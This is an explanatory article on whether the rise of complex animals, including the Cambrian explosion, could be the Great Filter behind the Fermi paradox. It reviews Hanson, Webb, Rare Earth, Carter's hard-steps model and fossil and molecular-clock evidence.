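# The Cambrian explosion as a possible Great Filter step toward intelligence

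## What the proposal says and where it appears

The Cambrian explosion is the rapid appearance of most major animal body plans in the fossil record, beginning about 539 million years ago. Life was already some 3 billion years old by then, and for most of that time it had consisted of single cells. A few writers on extraterrestrial life see the long delay as a possible sign that life starts on many planets but stays microscopic, because the step from cells to large, complex animals almost never happens. Without animals, a planet would have no species able to build radio telescopes or starships, so the rarity of that step may explain why humans have found no trace of intelligent life elsewhere.

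### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

The missing traces are a puzzle with a name, the Fermi paradox. Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was, and by "everybody" he meant aliens. The Galaxy holds perhaps 400 billion stars, many of them older than the Sun, so it seems reasonable to expect other civilisations, some with a very long head start. Nobody has seen a sign of one. (This is not a true logical paradox, as the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Fermi Paradox* entry points out. An expectation clashes with an observation, and the expectation may simply be wrong.)

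Michael Hart argued in 1975 that the distance between stars doesn't explain why no civilisation has reached us. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) retells his calculation that, at a tenth of the speed of light, a civilisation could send probes throughout the Galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, and in 2 million at most. The Galaxy is more than 10 billion years old. A civilisation with a head start of a few million years would have had time to get here, and many stars are older than the Sun by far more than that.

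The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, extended the argument from the Galaxy to everything astronomers can see. Even if most aliens preferred to stay at home, a few colonists could start an expansion, and they would change the places they reached. Solar collectors orbiting a star, for instance, would visibly alter its light. Yet physicists explain the stars and galaxies very well as dead matter. Hanson concludes that none of the roughly billion trillion stars in our past has given rise to a civilisation that spread through space and kept going. He calls whatever makes that outcome extremely unlikely the Great Filter, and the name is still used.

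To ask where the filter might sit, Hanson lists nine steps from lifeless matter to a civilisation that fills the visible universe:

1. the right star system, with organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. reproduction by sex
6. multi-cell life
7. big-brained animals that use tools
8. humanity as it is now
9. a colonisation explosion

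The simple cells of step 3 are prokaryotes, cells such as bacteria that have no nucleus. Step 4 is the appearance of eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus and internal organelles. Animals, plants and fungi are all eukaryotes.

The Cambrian explosion is not on Hanson's list, which he calls incomplete. The nearest entry, "multi-cell life", is much broader, since it also covers seaweeds and mushrooms. Animals first appear in step 7, where they already have tools and big brains, so the Cambrian explosion falls between these two entries. Hanson discusses it later in the paper, while looking for hard steps, which are required changes that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable.

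If the improbable steps on the list lie before step 8, our ancestors got through by luck and what lies ahead may be fairly easy. If the early steps were easy, nearly every civilization that reaches our stage must fail afterwards, through war, ecological collapse or something nobody has thought of. Hanson therefore thinks that discovering extraterrestrials would probably be bad news. Even microbes on Mars would be bad news if they had originated independently of life on Earth, because they would show that the steps up to simple cells are easy. A fossil animal would be much worse news than a fossil microbe, because it would show that step 6 is easy too. People who hope for a long human future thus have a reason to want animals to be rare, which is also a reason for them to check the argument carefully.

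Hanson thinks the biological steps are the most likely place for most of the filter. Explanations from alien psychology or politics, such as a loss of interest in expansion, have to hold for practically all alien civilizations, despite their different histories and motives. Biological explanations avoid this problem because a planet whose life stays single-celled never produces a civilization that could expand.

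### Webb's Solution 67

The best-known catalogue of answers to Fermi's question is *If the universe is teeming with aliens ... where is everybody?* by the physicist Stephen Webb, which has fifty answers in its first edition (2002) and seventy-five in its second (2015). In the second edition, the Cambrian explosion idea takes up about two pages of Solution 67, "The Prokaryote−Eukaryote Transition is Rare", under the subheading "Multicellular Organisms". None of the seventy-five solutions has the Cambrian explosion in its title. The 2002 edition had an entry with the same title as Solution 67, which Jeff Duntemann's review of that edition, *Where Is Everybody? by Stephen Webb*, lists as Solution 44.

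Solution 67 is mostly about cells. Webb thinks the eukaryotic cell may have been a freak event, for two main reasons. An ancestor of the eukaryotes had to lose its rigid cell wall, which would have killed most organisms, and the great benefit of losing it, being able to swallow food whole, came only later. Natural selection can't favor a harmful change because of a later benefit, so some lineage must have survived the loss by other means. Webb credits a new internal skeleton of protein filaments.

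The other reason concerns energy. A prokaryote generates its power across its outer membrane, and it needs genes close to that membrane to control the voltage. A larger cell has more membrane, which needs more copies of the genes, so the energy available to each copy hardly rises. Webb takes this argument from the biochemists Nick Lane and William Martin, who calculated that a typical eukaryote has tens of thousands of times more energy per gene than a typical prokaryote would have if it were enlarged to the same size. Eukaryotes escaped this limit when one cell came to live inside another and its descendants became mitochondria, which generate the cell's power. As far as anyone can tell, that happened once, though Webb allows that the first success may have prevented later ones.

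Others besides Webb suspected this step. In *The Great Filter*, an online exchange that predates the paper of that name, Hanson (1996) replied to Eric Watt Forste, who had provisionally concluded that the leap to eukaryotic cells was the whole filter. Hanson found this plausible but worried that the jump might have been many small, slow steps that the fossil record misses.

Webb turns to animals after discussing the cell. He writes that the Cambrian explosion seems to have been "a key step on the path to intelligent life", though he adds that the details are far from clear. Fossils show that large animals with hard parts became common in the Cambrian, but small soft ones may have lived long before without leaving fossils. Animals still appeared late by any dating, and Webb offers two suggestions for why complex creatures took about 3 billion years to evolve.

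One possible barrier is oxygen. Early microbes released it for some 2 billion years, but for most of that time iron in the oceans and other sinks absorbed it. Even after oxygen began to build up in the air, it stayed far below today's level until about 550 million years ago. Animals living with so little oxygen would have had to rely on it diffusing into their tissues, which is slow, so they would have been tiny and thin. Then the level rose again, for reasons Webb calls not entirely clear. Gills, hearts and haemoglobin evolved, bodies became bulkier, and perhaps the arrival of predators drove other animals to grow shells. Webb suggests that this last rise in oxygen may not have been inevitable, and that it may never happen on most planets.

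The other suggestion is geological. Continents usually gather and break up fairly quickly, but Webb describes a supercontinent, Rodinia, that held together from about 1.8 billion to about 750 million years ago. (Geologists mostly keep the name for the later part of that span.) The Earth's mantle was then so hot that it softened the ocean crust, and sinking slabs could not pull the continent apart as they would today. The geologists Peter Cawood and Chris Hawkesworth found that oxygen levels held steady during this period and that there was no major glaciation, whereas both oxygen and ice varied more before and after. Webb suggests that the eukaryotic cell may have needed this stability, and that complex animals may have been a response to the upheaval when Rodinia broke up. If so, complex animals might never evolve on a planet whose geology is too active for the eukaryotic cell to arise or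 too static to cause such an upheaval.

Webb often writes "perhaps" in these pages. He gives a detailed mechanism for why complex cells should be rare, but for animals he has only a long wait and two environmental changes that came at about the right time. The environmental explanations are also of a different kind, because if oxygen or plate movements held animals back, the improbable thing is a planet with the right history. Evolution might produce animals quite reliably on any such planet.

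Webb doesn't keep the two transitions separate. Near the start of Solution 67, he imagines a Galaxy full of planets where life has stalled as prokaryotes, but by the end he suggests that "life elsewhere in the Galaxy has stalled at the unicellular stage". An ocean full of amoebas, which are single-celled eukaryotes, would refute the first claim but fit the second. Webb blurs the transitions again in the book's concluding chapter, where he mentions complex, multicellular organisms and then asks why anyone should expect life to get beyond the prokaryotic grade. He opens Solution 68, which is about toolmaking, by supposing that once the eukaryotic cell exists, "complex animal life will eventually make an appearance", though he grants this only to move the discussion along. Webb therefore covers everything between bacteria and animals in one entry, assumes in the next that all of it has happened,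 and devotes no entry to whether animals are improbable in their own right.

### The earlier version in *Rare Earth*

Two years before Webb's first edition, Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee of the University of Washington published *Rare Earth: Why Complex Life Is Uncommon in the Universe*, a book that the habitability researcher Ramses Ramirez calls influential. They argue that microbes may be common in the universe while animals are rare, and they attribute that rarity to many causes. A 2019 Wikipedia summary, which Energy Skeptic's *Rare Earth* reprints, lists ten requirements for complex life. Most are astronomical or geological, such as a suitable region of the Galaxy, a giant guardian planet like Jupiter, a large moon and plate tectonics. The tenth is whatever led to the eukaryotic cell, sexual reproduction and the Cambrian explosion.

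That last item combines even more than Webb does, covering steps 4, 5 and 6 of Hanson's list, and the phrase "whatever led to" leaves the cause open. However, *Rare Earth* focuses on animals, which Solution 67 does only in part. Its argument also means the proposal doesn't require a freak event in evolution. If animals need ten or so independent pieces of planetary luck, they will be rare even if none of the ten is very improbable alone.

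### The argument in three premises

Pulled out of these sources and put in order, the case for animals as the Great Filter looks like this:

1. A spacefaring civilisation requires intelligence, and intelligence requires complex animals.
2. Animals are improbable even on planets that already have complex cells.
3. They are improbable enough to explain the silence.

These writers give the least defence for the premise that intelligence requires animals, probably because it looks safe. Webb remarks that plants and fungi have had as long as animals to evolve intelligence since their lineages split from ours, and have not done so. But one planet's history can't rule out another route. If intelligence could arise without anything like an animal, a shortage of animals would not explain why we see no signs of other civilisations, and something else would have to block that route too. Hanson argues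 more generally that radically different paths to a lasting civilisation would deepen the puzzle, because the filter along our own path would then have to be even larger.

The proposal concerns animals specifically because it says they are unlikely "even on planets that already have complex cells." If the eukaryotic cell was a one-off accident, nearly every living planet has only bacteria, which would explain the silence even if complex cells always led to animals. Lane and Martin's energy argument, the strongest material in Solution 67, supports that scenario. It doesn't show that animals are improbable, which would take evidence about what happened after eukaryotes appeared.

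The rarer complex cells are, the less improbable animals need to be for Earth to have the Galaxy's only civilisation. Webb cites an estimate of 100 billion habitable, Earth-like planets in the Galaxy, though he thinks it may be optimistic. This example assumes, for simplicity, that animals always lead to a civilisation. If complex cells arose on every one of those planets, the chance of animals following would have to be about one in 100 billion, or lower, for us to expect Earth to have the only civilisation. If complex cells arose on only one planet in a million, there would be 100,000 candidates, and a chance of one in 100,000 would be enough.

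Hanson's standard is stricter. Even one origin of life per galaxy would not be rare enough, because colonists from another galaxy should have had time to arrive. To account for a billion trillion silent stars, Hanson divides the filter among eleven steps: nine in biology, one for getting the right planet, and one for humanity's survival from here on. Each step would need to cut the odds by an average factor of about one hundred. An animal step with odds of about one in a hundred is much easier to believe in than one with odds of one in 100 billion, but it would supply only two of the twenty-two factors of ten in Hanson's total.

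## How the hard-steps model works and where it places animals

Hanson took the idea of a hard step from the physicist Brandon Carter, who had noticed that the time humans took to appear on Earth matches the Sun's lifetime to within a factor of about two. The Earth was a little under 5 billion years old when humans appeared, and the Sun will burn hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years in total. The match is odd because the first figure depends on biology and the second on nuclear physics, with no obvious connection between them. For all anyone knew, evolution might typically need anywhere from a hundred million to a hundred trillion years to produce intelligence.

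### Carter's argument

*The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983) compared the Sun's lifetime with the average time intelligence would take to evolve if planets lasted forever. Nobody knows that average, but it must be much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, roughly equal to it, or much longer.

Suppose it is much shorter. Then intelligence should have turned up early, and we ought to find ourselves on a young Earth. Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for so long a delay. (Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, quote the phrase because they think geology supplies several reasons, the slow rise of oxygen among them.)

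If the average time intelligence takes to evolve roughly equaled the Sun's lifetime, that would fit the date when we appeared, but it would require another coincidence. The average could fall anywhere across many powers of ten, and only a small part of that range is near 10 billion years. Carter would adopt this option only if evidence ruled out the other two.

That leaves the possibility that intelligence takes, on average, much longer to evolve than the Sun's lifetime. On nearly every planet, the star would then die before intelligence evolved. Observers would exist only on the exceptions, where intelligence evolved before the star died, most probably well into its life. They would see the same coincidence we see, however improbable their existence was. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves on planets where every required step succeeded.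 Carter concluded that our evolution required at least one step, and probably no more than two, that was highly improbable in the time available.

The argument applies to the whole sequence from chemistry to people, and one very unlikely step anywhere in it would produce the same coincidence. Carter's own candidates in 1983 were the genetic code and a late advance in the brain. Animals became part of the discussion when Carter and others used the mathematics to count and date the steps.

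### The mathematics of hard steps

Suppose intelligence needs *n* hard steps in a fixed order, and each has a constant chance per year, λ, of occurring once the previous one has. All of them must happen within the habitable window *W*, the time during which the planet can support the life in question.

For a hard step, λ*W* is far below 1. The chance of success in any one year is then almost the same late in the window as early in it, because the step has probably not happened yet. Multiply the steps together, and every set of waiting times that fits into the window has the same probability density, λ₁λ₂…λₙ. Adding up all the sets that fit gives the chance of completing the chain:

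P ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × Wⁿ / n!

The chance of completing *n* hard steps grows as the *n*th power of the time a planet stays habitable. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce intelligence. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) apply this to red dwarf stars, which last about a trillion years. If red dwarf planets were as hospitable as Earth, they should have produced nearly all observers, and we should expect to orbit a red dwarf. The researchers therefore predict that something makes these planets worse for complex life by a factor of more than 10,000, which astronomers may be able to check.

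On the planets that succeed, every set of waiting times that fits within *W* is equally likely, so the individual λs no longer matter. The dates of the steps are distributed like *n* points placed at random on a line of length *W*. These points divide the line into *n* + 1 pieces: the *n* waits and the time left over at the end. All the pieces have the same distribution, so each averages *W*/(*n* + 1), however hard the steps are.

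Hanson illustrates the model with someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials of ten digits each, and would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Only about one attempt in ten thousand opens all five. In the successful attempts, the average times are 0.0096, 0.075, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, with 0.24 hours left over. The two easy locks take roughly their usual time, while the last two take the same time as each other, although one is ten times harder. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, add that a lock with an expected time of a million years would also take a fraction of an hour in the successful attempts, though success would be far rarer.

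Carter proved the result for steps of equal difficulty, and Hanson checked by simulation that it also holds for unequal ones. According to Hanson's post *New Hard Steps Results*, the mathematician David Aldous then extended it to branching histories in which any of several processes could happen first.

Dates therefore give some evidence of how many hard steps there were, mainly through the time left in the window. In 1983 Carter assumed the window would last until the Sun ran out of hydrogen. That left about half the window unused, which suggested one or two steps. But the Sun brightens as it ages, and later climate models predicted that Earth would become too hot for complex life much sooner. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume this will happen 0.8 to 1.3 billion years from now. With a window of 5.5 billion years and 1 billion left, the formula gives four or five steps.

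That count is uncertain because it is based on the time left over on one planet, which could vary widely by chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an analysis in which the 95 per cent confidence interval includes as many as 12 steps. A single hard step can't be ruled out either, since it would leave a billion years or less about 18 per cent of the time.

### How well animals fit the timetable

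*Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) uses the shorter window and proposes six hard steps, or five if life began on Earth rather than on Mars. Animals are the fifth of the six. The table compares Carter's dates with those the formula gives for six steps in a 5.5-billion-year window that opened 4.5 billion years ago. All figures are in billions of years before the present.

| Step | Expected date | Standard deviation | Carter's date |
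|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.7 | 0.7 | too early to date |
| Photosynthetic bacteria | 2.9 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Eukaryotes | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.8, perhaps 2.5 |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Animals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Human civilisation | 0.2 in the future | 0.7 | now |

The fifth step should come five-sevenths of the way through the window, 3.9 billion years after it opened, or about 0.6 billion years ago. Animals appeared at almost exactly that time, but the match is weak evidence for the model because the standard deviation is longer than the time since the Cambrian explosion. A date of 1.4 billion or 100 million years ago would also have fitted.

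The number of steps hardly matters either. If animals were the third of four steps, the expected date would be 1.2 billion years ago, give or take 1.1 billion. If they were the seventh of eight, it would be 0.2 billion years ago, give or take 0.7 billion. The real date is well within both ranges. The match is not an independent test, though, since Carter chose six steps partly because the palaeontologist William Schopf had identified four major transitions, including animals, at suitable intervals between the first life and humans.

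The regular spacing of such lists is also weaker support than it seems. Random points on a line fall unevenly, and Hanson puts the standard deviation of the gaps at 76 per cent of their mean or more. Mills and colleagues assembled the five most popular candidates, with animals fourth, and found gaps averaging 0.84 billion years with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. If anything, these gaps are more regular than random points would produce. With so few gaps, that may be luck, or it may reflect how people choose milestones when they divide up a long history.

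An easy step should happen soon after it becomes possible, as with the first two locks. Carter's dates leave 600 million years between sex and animals, so if animals could have evolved at any point in that time, the step was probably not very easy. This assumes that nothing outside biology was holding animals back. Even then, the length of the delay doesn't indicate whether the expected wait was 10 billion years or 10 billion trillion.

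### Who counts animals as a hard step

Specialists disagree about whether animals belong on the list of hard steps. Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists and found the origin of life and the arrival of humans on all eight, the eukaryotic cell on six and animals on four. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who proposed ten steps in 1986, left out the origin of animals but included the chordates (the group that contains vertebrates), the internal skeleton and the precursor of the eye.

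Hanson's 1998 paper treats the Cambrian explosion as a double step. The explosion coincided with the break-up of a supercontinent and the end of a severe ice age, so Hanson suggests that a biological hard step first created the potential for large animals, and a random environmental event later allowed them to evolve. If so, the fossils date the environmental event, and the biological change could have happened much earlier. One of the two steps would then be an event in the planet's history, as in Webb's suggestions about oxygen and continents.

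Hanson's full sequence has roughly seven to nine biological steps about 0.3 billion years apart. Since the time left over should match the typical gap, Hanson predicted that the window would close in about 0.3 billion years and offered this as a test. More recent estimates put the remaining time at around a billion years, which counts against steps this close together. If the average time left were 0.3 billion years, a planet would have a billion years left only about 4 per cent of the time.

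Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, puts the number of hard steps below ten and gives four as the best guess. One of Watson's candidates is the specialisation of cells that allows a body to have organs. Animals need this, but plants have specialised cells too.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also work with four transitions: the origin of life, eukaryotes, sex, and intelligence with language. They leave out multicellular life because biologists think it originated more than 40 separate times. Repeated origins are better evidence of a step's difficulty than dates are. Observers will always find that every required step happened at least once on their planet, but this selection effect doesn't make a second occurrence more likely. In their calculations, one independent repeat is enough to rule out the extremely long expected waits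 that a single success cannot.

However, the 40 origins include every kind of multicellular organism, and most led to nothing like an animal. They show that cells readily form lasting groups. Whether they also show that animals could evolve easily depends on what else animal evolution required.

### How improbable animals would have to be

A hard step can still be a weak filter. Carter's example is throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is easy in hundreds of throws and hard in a dozen. Even with a dozen throws, it happens about one time in four. If the evolution of animals were a step of this kind, it would reduce the number of civilisations in the Galaxy but still leave many.

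Several such steps together may also account for only a small part of the Great Filter. If six steps each had an expected wait equal to the whole 5.5-billion-year window, about one planet in 1,700 would complete all six in time. On Hanson's original figures, the Filter has to stop all but one in 10²², so a history with much the same timetable as ours could still fall far short of explaining why we see no other civilizations.

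Hanson divides the filter among eleven steps. A factor of 100 for a biological step then means an expected wait of about 30 billion years, a hundred times the typical gap. If the step to animals accounted for the entire factor of 10²² and the other steps contributed nothing, the expected wait would be about 3 × 10³⁰ years, more than 10²⁰ times the age of the universe.

Hanson never proposed so uneven a filter, and his later estimate requires a weaker one. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson (2025) estimates that there is roughly one highly visible, expanding civilisation per million galaxies. If each galaxy has 100 billion habitable planets, the generous figure that Webb cites for ours, that is one such civilisation per 10¹⁷ habitable planets. This requirement is 100,000 times looser than the earlier one, but for animals alone to meet it, the expected wait for them to evolve would still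 have to be about 3 × 10²⁵ years.

Waits on that scale are possible in principle. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if a transition needs a specific combination of *N* yes-or-no elements, with no advantage until all are in place, its rate falls as 2 to the power −*N*. About 73 elements would be enough to lower the rate by a factor of 10²². They discuss such bottlenecks for the origin of life, the eukaryotic cell and language. Anyone who argues that the origin of animals accounts for most of the filter needs to identify a comparable mechanism for it, because the timing can't reveal one.

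### From early animals to humans

If hard steps fall at random across the window, few should land in any short part of it. In the six-step version, the 539 million years since the Cambrian explosion began would contain an average of 0.6 hard steps. Carter places one in that period, our own emergence. Hanson places the amniote egg there, which allowed animals to colonise land about 300 million years ago, and perhaps a capacity for language in mammals. He places at most one hard step in the last hundred million years.

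Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, add to the model disasters that can undo a step already taken. If these disasters harm complex life more than simple life, the steps cluster towards the present, and the last 500 million years may contain hard steps that earlier writers overlooked.

Shulman and Bostrom care about the recent history of brains because it bears on machine intelligence. Some forecasters had argued that engineers should be able to build a human-level mind before long, since blind evolution produced one. The selection effect weakens that argument because evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. A shortage of hard steps in the recent history of brains restores some of the argument's force.

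There is also evidence from living animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since independently evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. Getting from a simple animal to a clever one was therefore probably not a hard step, although getting from a clever animal to a human may have been. However, the wormlike ancestor already had a nervous system, which Shulman and Bostrom describe as having evolved only once. If producing that ancestor took extraordinary luck, all its descendants would have benefited from it, so comparing them could not reveal it.

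## Which event in the rise of animals could be the rare one

The wormlike ancestor that humans share with octopuses lived at least 20 million years before the Cambrian explosion began. If producing it took extraordinary luck, the lucky step came before the explosion. Most versions of the proposal blur this distinction because they use "Cambrian explosion" for four different events: cells starting to live in simple groups, some groups becoming complex bodies with specialised cells, one complex lineage becoming the animals, and the animals diversifying into creatures with skeletons, guts, eyes and nervous systems. Life on another planet could stall before any of these.

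### Four events under one name

Cells form groups easily. Halling, Goodson and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity*, count well over 25 separate origins among eukaryotes alone, and their figures put the first multicellular algae more than a billion years ago. (The date is uncertain, partly because some early fossils could be either many cells or one large cell with many nuclei.)

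Researchers have also produced a new origin of multicellularity in the laboratory. They placed a single-celled green alga in the centre of a dish whose outer rings were about two and four times as viscous as the centre, to imitate seawater cooling under global ice. The thickest liquid slowed single cells from about 11 micrometres a second to about 2, but colonies of four or eight cells, which evolved within 30 days, swam at about 15. The colonies kept producing colonies for more than 70 generations after their return to ordinary liquid. This alga has multicellular relatives, so it may have been more predisposed to the change than most single-celled organisms. Intelligence presumably needs many cells, but a change that can happen in a month is a poor candidate for a filter.

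Complex multicellularity exists in animals, land plants and some fungi and seaweeds. Their ancestors evolved it separately, so it has no single date. Genetic estimates for the living groups of multicellular red and green algae cluster between about 1 billion and 635 million years ago. Intelligence seems to need this step too, because brains are made of specialised cells. Only a few of the 25 or more multicellular lineages reached it, which suggests that it is harder than forming a clump of cells. Still, it happened several times on one planet, which is hard to reconcile with an expected wait of many billions of years.

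Animals originated only once, as far as anyone knows. Estimates of the date range from more than 800 million to about 565 million years ago. The latest estimate is slightly younger than the oldest definite animal fossils. Mills and colleagues keep animal multicellularity among their candidate hard steps because it looks unique. Every known nervous system belongs to an animal, so intelligence on Earth depended on this step.

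The Cambrian diversification has the firmest date, because the period's lower boundary is about 538.8 million years old. The living phyla, major groups such as molluscs and arthropods, took longer to originate. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, estimate a little under 100 million years, starting before the Cambrian. The diversification was one episode, but it consisted of similar changes in many lineages. Intelligence probably needs only some of those changes. It needs nerves and sense organs, but octopuses are intelligent without bones or an outer shell.

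### Animals before the Cambrian

The oldest definite animal fossils from the Ediacaran period, which ran from 635 million years ago to the start of the Cambrian, are about 574 million years old. They include *Charnia*, a frond-shaped animal from Newfoundland that Carlisle and colleagues consider more closely related to jellyfish and worms than to sponges, although it had neither muscles nor nerves. *Auroralumina*, an early relative of the jellyfish, lived about 561 million years ago.

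Bilaterians, animals with a left and a right side such as worms, insects and vertebrates, were leaving trails by 560 to 555 million years ago. *Advent of three-dimensional sediment exploration reveals Ediacaran-Cambrian ecosystem transition* describes more elaborate activity preserved in Chinese limestone about 550 to 543 million years old.

Until recently, palaeontologists had found few body fossils to go with the trails. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The dawn of the Phanerozoic*, list only four Ediacaran genera of bilaterians known from body fossils, all of them controversial. They report more than 700 specimens from the Jiangchuan Biota in south-west China, between 554 and 539 million years old. Many are seaweeds, but 185 are of a worm that anchored itself with a disc and could turn the front of its gut inside out, presumably to feed.

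Four small specimens matter more for the ancestry of intelligence. Li and colleagues identify them as early relatives of starfish and acorn worms, which belong to the same large branch of animals as vertebrates. If they are right, the line leading to vertebrates had also separated by then, according to Oxford University's *Spectacular fossil treasure trove pushes back origins of complex animals* (2026). Four specimens are limited evidence for this, but the site's many worms show that bilaterians were already diverse.

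Palaeontologists may have missed such animals before the Jiangchuan finds because of how fossils were preserved. Most Ediacaran fossils are impressions in sandstone, while those from Jiangchuan are thin carbon films that preserve soft parts such as guts. Such films are common at famous Cambrian sites but rare in older rocks. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The terminal Ediacaran Tongshan Lagerstätte from South China*, report another Ediacaran example, about 551 to 544 million years old. Differences in preservation therefore probably explain some of the explosion's apparent suddenness.

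### How molecular clocks work, and why they disagree with the fossils

Another way to date the first animals is to compare the genes of living ones. After two lineages split, each accumulates changes in its DNA and proteins. If each changes at rate *r* and they split a time *T* ago, their living descendants differ by roughly 2*rT*. The comparison gives only the product of rate and time, so a large difference could mean rapid change or an early split.

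Researchers use fossils to separate the rate of genetic change from the time elapsed. They give some splits in the family tree a minimum age, based on the oldest fossil of a group, and a maximum age, before which the group probably did not exist. A statistical model then estimates the dates of the other splits while allowing the rate to vary between branches.

The maximum age is difficult to set because researchers must find rocks that should contain animal fossils if animals existed at the time, but don't. Carlisle and colleagues chose two Chinese sites, Lantian (about 602 million years old) and Weng'an (about 587 million), and concluded that animals originated between 613 and 593 million years ago. Rossi, Keating and colleagues (2026) also used Lantian in *Independent origins of spicules reconcile paleontological and molecular evidence* and dated the first sponges to about 608 million years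 ago.

Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, tested this reasoning on the Kheseen Biota, a group of fossils from Mongolia. It shares many microscopic species with Weng'an, preserved in phosphate in equally fine detail, and it too has no definite animals. But it is less than 550 million years old, and animals certainly existed by then. Their absence from Weng'an therefore doesn't show that they had not yet evolved. Their absence from Lantian is similarly weak evidence, since Miaohe, another Chinese site with comparable preservation, also has no definite animals and is about 551 million years old.

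Using older rocks to set the maximum age moves the estimated date of the first animals back by up to 200 million years. The table shows the dates from Carlisle and colleagues above the dates Lole Durbin and colleagues obtained with older limits. All figures are in millions of years ago.

| Basis for the maximum age | First animals | First bilaterians |
|---|---|---|
| Lantian and Weng'an, China (602 and 587) | 613.2–593.4 | 581.8–569 |
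| Chuar Group, United States (751) | 745.8 ± 27.0 | 667.4 ± 25.8 |
| Svanbergfjellet Formation, Svalbard (791) | 771.7 ± 39.6 | 681.8 ± 33.3 |
| Bitter Springs Group, Australia (830) | 790.6 ± 53.7 | 692.2 ± 41.3 |
| First great rise in oxygen (about 2,300) | 814 ± 90 | 705 ± 55 |

Except for the oxygen-based estimate, every date for the first animals is close to the maximum age that the researchers put in. The error ranges also shrink as that maximum approaches the age of the oldest fossils, so the narrow range from the Chinese sites doesn't indicate better evidence. Lole Durbin and colleagues favour 800 to 700 million years, but concede that their older rocks can't establish the absence of animals with much confidence either. They also cite fossil molecules about 650 million years old that resemble those of living sponges. Rossi and colleagues doubt this evidence because altered molecules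 from algae could look the same.

Molecular clocks should give somewhat older dates than fossils even if both are right. After two lineages split genetically, they have to become visibly different, and then a member of one has to die somewhere that will preserve it. Carlisle and colleagues' dates imply a gap of only about 19 million years for the first animals. The older clocks imply a gap of at least 125 million years, which is possible if early animals were tiny and soft. Nematode worms, for example, are abundant in low-oxygen seas today but have left hardly any marine fossils. Fossils alone show that animals existed at least 35 million years before the Cambrian.

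### What drove the diversification

One explanation starts with the genes that control how an embryo grows. Hox genes, for instance, mark positions along the body so that parts develop in the right places. Insects and vertebrates both have them, so their common ancestor must have had them before the Cambrian. New kinds of body could then evolve through changes in where and when such genes were active, without requiring a new set.

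Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution*, found some support for this order of events. They estimated how fast 2,232 anatomical features from 16 phyla had changed on each branch of the family tree. Change in features of development and reproduction sped up first, in the Ediacaran, especially on the long branch leading to the first animals. Features related to feeding, movement and the potential to leave fossils changed fastest around the start of the Cambrian.

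Guo and colleagues found no burst of evolution confined to the Cambrian. Peak rates were generally about ten times the background, though the branch leading to arthropods reached about 90 times the average. The anatomical pattern was similar on older and younger timescales. The researchers distrust the slowdown after the peak because their sample has few recent splits and would miss some later changes. The true contrast with the background may therefore be smaller than tenfold.

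The other main explanation is an arms race. Once animals began to hunt other animals, natural selection favoured prey with shells, burrows or faster reactions, and predators that could overcome those defences. Each improvement changed the conditions for other species, so eyes, jaws and armour could evolve in many lineages at once. Burrowers also changed those conditions by breaking up the microbial mats that covered the seabed.

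Predation alone can't explain the timing, because single-celled eukaryotes had already been eating one another for more than a billion years. Predators with muscles, nerves and guts were new, and they required the earlier changes in development. The two explanations therefore work better together.

### Whether the explosion was a lucky step

Skeletons are a good test of whether the explosion depended on a rare mutation, because animals evolved them repeatedly. Rossi and colleagues conclude that glassy spicules, the small rods that stiffen sponges' bodies, probably evolved four times within sponges alone. The ancestral sponge had no mineral skeleton. Several animal lineages separately evolved skeletons of calcium carbonate by adopting enzymes that cells already used for other jobs, such as controlling acidity. Mills and colleagues cite a count suggesting that image-forming eyes may have evolved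 40 times.

Suppose ten lineages evolved skeletons independently, each with an expected wait of a billion years. The chance that all ten would do so within a given 20-million-year span is about one in 10¹⁷. A selection effect doesn't explain this coincidence, because our existence didn't require molluscs and arthropods to evolve skeletons. A shared cause is far more likely, either an environmental change such as rising oxygen or the feedback between predators and prey.

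However, Cambrian animals inherited some of the traits they shared. Insects and vertebrates probably got their basic developmental genes, and perhaps their nerves and guts, from the same ancestor. The best reply for defenders of the proposal is therefore that the rare change came earlier and the explosion was its delayed result.

*Major Evolutionary Transitions and the Roles of Facilitation and Information* (Robin, Denton and colleagues, 2021) calls such a change a "facilitating" transition, meaning one that is necessary for a later upheaval but can't cause it alone. Its example is the eukaryotic cell, which remained a minor part of bacterial ecosystems for about a billion years. Hanson's double step has the same structure. The reply is reasonable, but it makes an earlier event the improbable one instead of the explosion.

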